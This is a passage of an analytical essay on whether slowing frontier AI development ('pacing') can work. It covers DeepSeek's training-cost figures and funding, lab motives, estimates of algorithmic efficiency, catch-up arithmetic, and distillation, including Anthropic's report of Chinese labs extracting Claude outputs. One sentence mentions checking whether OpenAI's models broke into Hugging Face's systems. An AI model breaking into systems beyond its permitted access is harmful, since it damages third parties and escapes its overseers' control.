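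Nearly two years later, there still seems to be no public evidence that High-Flyer was one of those short sellers, and Luckey offered none. Minevich, in *Is Deepseek more an attack on Wall Street than an AI innovation?*, found the timing dubious, and the investor Bill Ackman publicly wondered whether High-Flyer had made a fortune, but neither suspicion is evidence of a trade.

If anything, the timing counts against the allegation. DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure a month before Nvidia's shares crashed, in a technical report that also listed what the figure left out. It released R1 on 20 January, a week before the crash, without giving a cost, although $294,000 would have attracted much more attention. A fund that had planned this would have had to hold its bet for weeks without knowing whether investors would react.

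The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek*, discusses a different suspicion about the same crash, that insiders sold Nvidia shares because they knew President Trump was about to threaten tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which he did late that Monday. Mowshowitz doubted it, since investors already knew about part of the threat and Nvidia's share price hardly moved after the announcement.

He also disagreed with Luckey about the $5.6 million. He thought "we mostly did this to ourselves" by treating the chip time for V3 as the full cost of creating R1. Gavin Baker, an investment manager at the Boston hedge fund Atreides, made much the same correction, according to Fortune (2025). Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* reports that David Sacks did too, calling the figure "highly misleading" because it excluded hardware and research. All three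 objected to how people interpreted the number, and DeepSeek had made the main objection itself.

There is further reason to suspect that DeepSeek was hiding chips. SAN's *DeepSeek faces federal investigation over how it got its AI chips* cites a Bloomberg report that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained banned chips through third parties in Singapore. In April 2025 a House committee asked Nvidia for information about its sales. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the committee alleged Liang Wenfeng controlled DeepSeek and High-Flyer as parts of an "integrated ecosystem" with links to state-connected hardware distributors.

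The $5.6 million figure would be a poor way to hide a stockpile of chips, because it covers only the use of 2,048 chips for about two months. A lab that owned 50,000 more could report the same figure. Even if DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s, which it wasn't allowed to buy, the cost would have been similar, since the H800 calculates just as fast. Lying about the kind of chip would matter mainly for export controls.

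Proof that High-Flyer had bet against Nvidia wouldn't show that the figure was false either. A fund that knows something true and surprising before other investors do can profit from it without making anything up, and with less legal risk than if it lied. Ackman thought such trades would be legal unless DeepSeek had lied about the cost.

If DeepSeek lied and V3 really cost hundreds of millions of dollars, people who argue that cheap training defeats pacing would lose their most famous example. Fewer labs could then afford to train a model like V3 outside an agreement than people now suppose.

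### DeepSeek's own valuation

DeepSeek turned down outside money for more than two years, so it had no outside investors to impress when it published the $5.6 million figure. It now has many. It is natural to suspect the company of trading on a reputation for cheapness, though nobody prominent seems to have accused it of that outright. Fortune's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes investors' enormous interest partly to the company's success in building an advanced model with fewer computing resources.

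DeepSeek began its first outside funding round in April 2026 and closed it in June, raising about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, according to *新股消息* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site JRJ. Under unusual terms reported in TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, every investor except the national AI fund had to invest through an entity held by Liang, give up voting rights and keep the shares for five years.

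Within weeks DeepSeek was negotiating a second round that would value it at about 480 billion yuan ($71 billion) before the new money. Then a transcript of a meeting between Liang and unidentified people spread on Chinese social media. In it he reportedly discussed his reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States. On 25 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors that the deal was suspended, partly because the posts had frustrated Liang.

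The suspension didn't last. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek had completed the round in October and might list in Shanghai in early 2027. DeepSeek had raised its target at least twice, from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). TMTPost puts the final amount at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) and the valuation at 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion).

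Most of this comes from unnamed sources, but the size of the second round is fairly certain because several news organisations reported similar amounts. One of them, The Information, obtained details of the deal, which it reported in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

The leaked remarks are much less certain. Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript, and DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to its questions. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats the remarks as genuine. Liang's reported frustration suggests he said something of the kind, but a distorted version could have frustrated him just as much.

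If he did say it, he wasn't pitching investors on low costs. A founder who wanted them to believe that clever methods had made chips unimportant would be unlikely to dwell on his need for Nvidia's. He might well dwell on it if he were raising money to buy chips, and JRJ says DeepSeek wanted the new capital mainly for computing infrastructure, model development and staff.

TMTPost reports that DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, though it doesn't give a source for the number. That is about $1.6 billion, or nearly 300 times the reported cost of V3's final run. The second funding round alone would pay for about 2,800 such runs. One reason DeepSeek raised so much was that the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million yuan to about 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. Investors who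 heard all this can't have thought DeepSeek needed only $6 million for its next model.

They may still have paid too much, but for a different reason. Liang reportedly told investors in September that DeepSeek was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and that raising its prices hadn't driven customers away. TMTPost reports revenue of only 475 million yuan, about $71 million, from January to July. At the rate Liang gave, DeepSeek would earn more than that in a month. Both numbers could be right, since sales were growing very fast, but someone valuing the company at $92 billion is relying heavily on a few recent months.

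DeepSeek has also passed up chances to advertise its low costs. It did not disclose what V4 cost to train, though it released the model the same year it sought outside money.

DeepSeek's size and state backing matter more for pacing than the price investors paid. In January 2025 people could imagine it as one of many small labs that might defy an agreement. It has now raised about $23 billion in two funding rounds, and TMTPost reports that state-owned capital supplied 27% of the second. A company with that much money could keep training large models while American labs waited. But it is also easy to find, and Beijing has influence over it as both an investor and a regulator, though Liang has kept voting control.

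### Whether pacing protects the American labs

Critics accuse the American labs of exaggerating how much frontier AI costs, so that investors will believe no newcomer can take their customers. They also accuse the labs of exaggerating the danger, so that governments will adopt rules that keep newcomers out.

Karen Hao made a version of the first charge after R1's release. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that the labs' case for scaling had always been "more of an argument based in business than in science". The second charge is common among Chinese critics of pacing, such as Ma Jihua and Li Yuhua.

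The motive is plausible. Investors expected high costs to protect the leading labs from competition, and a lab about to go public would want them to keep believing that.

OpenAI's reaction to R1 was also what one would expect from a company with expensive plans. Altman praised the model but said more compute was "more important now than ever before". Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, thought people had overreacted, especially about cost. He argued that labs could now improve models through both pretraining and reasoning, and that OpenAI would put a lot of compute into both.

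OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this, but it has turned out to describe labs' behavior fairly well. Even Moonshot put its efficiency gains into a larger model.

In the same response, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, so its first reaction to a cheap rival was to speed up. A critic could reply that the labs asked for rules only after they had tried to outpace their rivals and failed. The labs say they asked because their models became more dangerous. Part of that explanation can be checked, since Hugging Face would know whether OpenAI's models had broken into its systems.

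Whether pacing would shut out cheap rivals depends on the rule. A cap on training runs restricts the biggest spenders first. A ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped Grok-3, which used at least ten times that much, but allowed DeepSeek V3. A waiting period is also hardest on the labs whose models contribute most to their research. Leading labs that wanted to suppress cheap competitors would be foolish to propose either rule unless they expected to write exemptions for themselves.

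Audits and safety assessments are different because much of their cost is fixed. If they cost every lab $20 million a year, that would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's estimated 2025 expenses, but 14% of what MiniMax spent in a year on research and development compute. Such a requirement could drive out small labs even if nobody intended it to. A speed limit that applied equally to every lab would also tend to keep the current leaders in front.

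The critics are right that parts of Amodei's proposed law could favour companies like his, but the parts that would slow development most directly would also restrict Anthropic.

Anthropic has already made some sacrifices without waiting for its rivals, including the 14-day wait and the six-week postponement of its next pretraining run. The postponement may be more than a gesture, because the commercial sacrifice could be larger than the safety benefit. Lifland estimates that it barely delays dangerous capabilities, but when the leading labs are only a few months apart, launching a model six weeks late can lose customers even if research has hardly slowed.

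Investors reportedly pushed Anthropic to keep its waiting period short, which is some evidence against the theory that pacing is meant to raise the company's valuation. It isn't conclusive, because investors who oppose a rule that binds only Anthropic might still welcome one that also binds its competitors. A better test would be whether the labs still supported a law that exempted small developers from the fixed costs while strictly limiting the largest ones.

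The theory also can't explain why people with no frontier model to sell want a slowdown. The AI Futures Project and Barnett's institute both favour much stricter limits than Amodei does, and their proposals would cost the leading labs a great deal.

Even if the accusation is true and some executives support pacing mainly for the money, the dangers could still be real, just as a company that sells smoke alarms can be right about fires. But governments would have good reason not to let the labs design the rules. Governments could, for example, base audit fees on how much compute a lab uses and choose the evaluators themselves.

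### How much a motive should count

Almost everyone who has commented on these costs has some interest in them. Amodei competes with DeepSeek, Sacks and Baker are investors, and Luckey runs a company that sells weapons to governments. Rejecting every figure that comes from an interested party would leave very few to work with.

A claim is evidence to the extent that the person would have been less likely to make it if it were false. In terms of odds,

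odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

If someone would make the same claim whether or not it was true, the claim has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. That is a reason to ignore the claim, but not to believe the opposite. If Amodei would accept a rival's low figure 80% of the time when it was true and only 20% of the time when it was false, his acceptance would multiply the odds by four. These percentages are invented, but he did accept the $6 million figure even though a higher one would have suited Anthropic better, so his acceptance is stronger evidence here than DeepSeek's own claim.

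A cost figure is better still if outsiders can check it without taking anyone's word. V3's figure nearly qualifies, because they can check everything behind the reported chip-hours except the amount of training data.

There may be a second source for the GPU-hours figure. Capacity reports that an American lawmaker's letter about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek cites internal reporting that V3 needed about 2.788 million GPU-hours. The letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, accuses Nvidia of giving DeepSeek extensive support, so Nvidia's engineers might have known the real number. If they measured the hours themselves, this would be strong confirmation from a company that lost almost $600 billion over the figure. But the number matches the one DeepSeek published, so they may have copied it.

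The American figures for single training runs are harder to check than DeepSeek's. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so outsiders can't count their parameters. The only sources for the figures are Altman, who said "more than $100 million" for GPT-4, and Amodei, who said "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who distrust the Chinese figure but accept the American ones are trusting the figures with less evidence behind them, at least for final runs.

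The best evidence of what whole research programmes cost comes from companies that have gone public, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, because a company that misstates its accounts to shareholders risks legal penalties. Going public does, however, give a company more reason to flatter its numbers. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, its prospectus may finally show what it spends on research. The same would apply to an American lab that went public, although company accounts rarely break down spending by model.

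## Whether efficiency gains help the followers or the leaders

Efficiency gains can help both followers and leaders. How soon a leader that slows down would lose its lead depends on how fast these gains come and whether they help both equally.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Most discussions start from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60, with the estimate by Ho and colleagues at the bottom and one from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, at the top.

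Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, Scher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then measured how quickly the compute fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

Each of these trends relies on a handful of models, so the results vary widely. The trend for one score implied that compute requirements fell 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, compute requirements would fall 240 million-fold in a year.

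One commenter thought Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had distorted Scher's result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16, with an average of 44. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. The commenter predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall nearly 13-fold in the following year, and Scher thought that quite likely.

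The estimates also differ because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while Scher's estimate includes some post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests. Scher also measures catch-up, which is how quickly later labs reach a level another lab has already reached. Those labs know the goal is achievable and can train on the first lab's outputs. Catch-up is the right measure for a follower, but it may greatly overstate how fast the frontier would advance if compute stopped growing.

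Similar estimates of algorithmic progress may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year with a figure of 3-fold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). Amodei's guess is about training, while the 3-fold figure is about running models. The price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and better hardware.

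Controlled experiments give much lower numbers. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach gets about 1.6-fold with the data and model size held fixed.

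| Source | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small pretraining experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
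| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, at fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | Not given here |

If data explains most of the gain, published research helps followers less, because labs rarely publish their best data. Followers have to collect, buy or generate their own.

The low experimental figures may also underestimate the gains at real labs. The podcast's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 330,000 times less than DeepSeek V3, and some improvements may help only in much larger runs.

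### Savings that grow with scale

OpenAI's GPT-2 came out almost six years before V3. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, V3's methods would be almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but Epoch AI notes that the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small model, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. The innovations they tested accounted for a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Published estimates for those they couldn't test, such as better data, contributed another factor of less than 10. At small scale, they could therefore explain a total gain of less than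 100-fold, compared with the estimated 22,000-fold.

They then compared the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models use today, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If these trends hold up to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much.

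Another change also helped large runs more than small ones. Labs had been making their models too big for the amount of training data, and correcting the balance cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Developers with little compute gained much less. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give from better chips. Small developers may also miss good ideas, because a method that works best at large scale can look useless in a small experiment.

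But DeepSeek trained V3 with more than 300 million times as much compute as 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it could benefit from the same innovations as the American labs. The finding is bad news for hobbyists and many university groups, but it is much weaker evidence about a follower with a tenth of a leader's compute.

The study's conclusion also relies on a very long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about 100,000 times larger. The study covers developments only up to 2023, before labs began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models on a large scale. Epoch AI adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily.

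*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until the lab gets more compute. If AI worked like this, a cap on training runs would eventually stop efficiency gains too, and a slowdown would be much easier to sustain.

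But labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a cap, researchers would have more reason to look for savings at a fixed scale, and might find them. The historical record isn't enough to settle this, because the leading labs have never had to work under a cap for long.

### What happens when only the leader stops

If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both adopt the same improvements, the leader will still have ten times as much effective compute, however fast efficiency rises.

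Take the same twelvefold growth in effective compute as before, with efficiency tripling each year and chips growing fourfold, close to the 4.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The follower then reaches the leader's present level in

log(10) / log(12) ≈ 0.93 years,

or about 11 months. By then the leader has moved on and is still 11 months ahead. If it stops, the follower catches up. The table sets the leader's starting level at 100.

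| Months | Follower | Leader if it continues | Leader if it stops |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 19 | 186 | 100 |
| 6 | 35 | 346 | 100 |
| 9 | 64 | 645 | 100 |
| 12 | 120 | 1,200 | 100 |

A complete six-week stop would cut the leader's advantage from 10-fold to about 7.5-fold. A one-year stop would eliminate it, which is a problem for anyone who wants both the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for and to stay ahead.

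A leader that slows down keeps its lead much longer than one that stops. If the leader's effective compute grew sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, the follower would need 3.3 years to catch up. If the leader stopped adding chips but both labs kept adopting better methods, the follower would need about 20 months. The same would be true if the leader stopped completely and the follower had been getting all its efficiency gains from the leader, because then only the follower's supply of chips would keep growing.

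Faster efficiency gains shorten the lead even when both labs benefit equally. With the same tenfold gap in chips and fourfold annual growth in chips, the lead is 15 months if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, 11 months at 3-fold, 7.5 months at 10-fold and 5 months at 60-fold. The leader's advantage in chips is the same in each case, but the follower needs less time to make up for it.

Efficiency gains that grow with scale lengthen the lead slightly. Suppose a method's efficiency gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A leader with 10 times the follower's compute then has 20 times as much effective compute, but each chip the follower adds also provides more effective compute, so the lead grows only from about 11 months to about 12.

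The size of the American lead over China does little to show which efficiency estimate is right unless one also knows how much compute each lab has. Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in November 2026. With fourfold annual growth in chips and a tenfold gap in compute, that lead fits efficiency gains of 5- to 25-fold a year. With the 3.5-fold gap that Parrack estimates between individual labs, it fits gains of only 1.3- to 3-fold.

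### Diminishing returns and the tenfold gap

A tenfold advantage in effective compute might eventually stop giving a meaningful advantage in capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that it will in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so effective compute grows about 4-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one.

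They measure performance by loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. In their model,

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. If a small developer is 1.0 above it, a rival with ten times the compute is 0.7 above it, a difference of 0.3. Once the small developer gets within 0.1 of the floor, the same tenfold advantage is worth only 0.03.

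At first the large developer pulls ahead because its compute grows much faster. By the paper's formula, the gap peaks about 3.3 years after $1,000 was enough to train the best model, and then shrinks towards zero. Using an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the leaders have a large advantage a "governance window", because regulators then have only a few developers to deal with. Afterwards, dangerous abilities could spread to people with very small budgets. They suggest that a safety-minded lab could gain more time to prepare by investing faster, which is an argument against slowing that lab down. But investing faster helps only if the lab uses its head start for safety work and its rivals don't speed up their own investment in response.

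Their forecast assumes that algorithmic progress continues, reaches everyone and helps at every scale, and that all developers are trying to predict the same kind of human text. They concede that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could change the last assumption, because models can then learn skills that aren't in the text. Their evidence from actual models is mixed. Cheap commercial models were catching up with the best ones on a popular test, but among open models of a fixed size the gap seemed steady or growing.

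Three of the same group's researchers and two colleagues have since narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap must eventually close on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100, provided that performance never falls as compute rises. On a measure without a ceiling, under a mild condition on how smoothly it grows, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(C)), where C is compute. This is so slow that even a measure that rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute grows too fast for the gap to close.

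The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose that a task has n steps, a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and one mistake ruins the task. The longest task that it completes half the time has about

n ≈ 0.69 / ε steps.

A follower with a 1% error rate can manage tasks of 69 steps, and a leader with a 0.5% error rate can manage 139. If both later cut their error rates tenfold, the difference between those rates falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points. But the follower can then manage 693 steps and the leader 1,386, so the leader's advantage in task length grows tenfold.

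Some dangers, such as helping a novice follow a known recipe for a weapon, may require only a fixed level of capability, which followers will eventually reach. But in a contest between hackers and defenders, or between two AI research programmes, the side with the slightly better model may keep winning. A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat any human, but it would still lose to a stronger program.

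Epoch AI's April 2026 essay is about whether much richer followers, with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, can make up the difference over the next few years. They could do so by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

It is most sceptical that followers have an advantage in invention. Scarce compute can push a lab to take risks on more efficient designs, as DeepSeek has done, but the leaders can run more experiments and offer higher salaries. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, developed the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

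Followers can copy leaders quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI announced o1, other labs built reasoning models within months, some with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of its very rough guess for o1. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their weights and methods. A follower that learns a new method may need about three months for another training run, during which the leader keeps improving.

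Distillation helps the followers more than the leaders, though Epoch AI doubts that it cuts the compute they need tenfold. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't keep up at the frontier, but doesn't rule out a breakthrough. This conclusion depends on most efficiency gains helping both sides and on the gap in compute lasting. Epoch AI expects the gap to last two or three years, but is much less sure after that, when China may be making more of its own chips.

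The two forecasts are compatible. A developer on a tiny fixed budget could eventually match the best models on tests with a ceiling, even if a much richer follower can't take the lead this decade. For decisions about pacing, Epoch AI's conclusion matters more to a government worried about losing a race in the next few years, while the meek-models result matters more to one worried that somebody will eventually misuse a capability that has become cheap.

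### What labs did after DeepSeek

Amodei predicted that labs would put their savings from cheaper training into better models. If cheap training mainly helped followers, the leaders might be expected to lose interest in ever-larger clusters instead. In February 2025 the journalist Lovely quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the Jevons paradox, the tendency for people to use more of a resource when technology makes its use more efficient. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* predicted that demand for powerful chips would keep growing for the same reason.

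Lovely found that the big technology companies were sticking to plans for massive spending increases after the market crash. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were heading for $725 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

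This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had not made big clusters pointless, or at least that investors did not believe it had. It is weaker evidence that cheap training caused the spending. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Oracle had announced Stargate, a data-centre project costing $100 billion to $500 billion, before the crash. Much of the money also pays for serving customers, so total spending can't show how much of the savings went into better models. The larger training runs at DeepSeek and Moonshot are better evidence of that.

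Chip rents have been less consistent. Rents should have fallen if efficient training had reduced the need for chips. Lovely cites a SemiAnalysis report that the rent for Nvidia's H100 "exploded" after V3's release and that the rise didn't slow after R1's. But the rent fell a long way during 2025. Amazon cut its price by about 44% in June, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*, and by the end of the year smaller providers were charging as little as $1.49 an hour.

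Rents then rose again. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (Jeong, 2026) put the rent at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month. By mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

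Renting an H100 became more expensive in spring 2026, even though the chip dates from 2022. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for Anthropic's models, the popularity of open models such as Kimi K2.5, and AI companies raising money to buy compute. Of these, the open models are the most directly linked to cheap training, since people need chips to run them. But Jeong's report suggests that customers also turned to H100s because they couldn't get enough newer chips, which would push up rents even if efficiency had no effect on demand.

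The forecasts about profits have been less accurate so far. Lovely and Bruegel both expected a price war that would squeeze the labs' margins. Prices fell, but they were already falling quickly before R1. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a more than tenfold drop in the price of a given level of performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

Cheap rivals haven't stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from earning money that they can spend on more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Both companies may still have thin margins despite this growth in revenue.

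The most direct sign of race pressure is Altman's promise, after R1, to bring some releases forward. OpenAI soon released o3-mini, at roughly twice DeepSeek's price. The company was already working on o3, so R1 probably changed the timing of its releases more than its plans. Even so, the change suggests leaders may find it hard to slow down voluntarily when a follower does well.

DeepSeek didn't start the race, though. CSIS notes that three other Chinese labs announced models before the Lunar New Year in late January 2025 and said their models matched or beat o1 on important tests. R1 was only days old, so the labs could hardly have built those models in response to it.

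AI development has also sped up since then for reasons that may have little to do with cheap rivals. Globaia summarises a review of Anthropic by the independent evaluator METR, which examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October. If that is right, pressure from cheap rivals could have played only a small direct part, though it may also have been one of the reasons Anthropic gave AI so much of the work.

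## Whether followers would slow down if the leaders did

By the arithmetic in the previous section, a follower with a tenth of a leader's chips would catch up in about 11 months if the leader stopped and the follower kept improving at its usual speed. But some of that speed may come from the leader, which shows what is possible and sells access to models whose outputs the follower can train on. Stopping the leader will eventually slow the follower too if the follower's runs are cheap for these reasons, but a follower whose runs are cheap because of its own methods will keep improving and overtake the leader.

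The difference matters most for unilateral pacing, in which the American labs slow down without a deal with China. Under a verified agreement, inspectors could hold every lab to the same speed, wherever it got its ideas. Without one, little would hold the followers back except a shortage of chips and their dependence on the leaders. The leaders would also all have to slow down together. If Anthropic alone slowed down, Chinese labs could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

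### Ideas, examples and staff

Followers can already read the papers the leaders have published, so a pause would deprive them only of later discoveries. Many of the ideas in recent Chinese models also came from outside the leading labs. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that it credits to outside researchers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, traces part of Kimi K3's design to work that academics did much to develop. A closely related method appeared in late 2024, and frontier-scale models were using such methods by mid-2026. University researchers would presumably keep publishing while the leading labs paused.

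Some pacing proposals would give followers access to more of the leaders' research. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes requiring American labs to publish their safety research, which Chinese labs could then read.

Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several other runners ran soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, each costs the same to try, and only one works. A lab that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average to find it, while a lab that knows which one worked needs one.

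A new product usually doesn't reveal everything followers need to copy it. OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length worked, but not exactly how to do it. During a pause, nobody would demonstrate the next advance, so followers would have to try more approaches that fail. They already pay for many failed attempts, judging by how much MiniMax and Z.ai spend on experiments.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Epoch AI notes that some move from OpenAI to smaller labs such as Mistral in France, but many others move from universities to the richest labs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These moves probably favour the leaders at present. A long pause might reverse that if researchers who wanted to keep building stronger models left for labs that hadn't stopped.

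### How much distillation saves

Distillation is the channel that most clearly favours followers. Epoch AI's best-documented example is the group of smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
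| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student uses about 1/25 as many parameters as R1 and still solves most of the MATH problems. But it does badly on the harder AIME problems, and its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by at least a hundred times on MATH. This gap suggests that distillation transfers particular skills much better than general ability. The students' performance also depended on pretraining that Alibaba had already paid for.

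Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

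Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut a follower's compute needs several-fold. At the growth rates used earlier, a threefold cut would shorten an 11-month lag to about six months.

A lab that relies on distillation can't get far ahead of the models it learns from, though Interconnects points out that a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Leaders can also withhold their best models or release them only to selected customers, which leaves followers with weaker models to distill.

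### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using Claude, against its terms of service, to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and also grade answers, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

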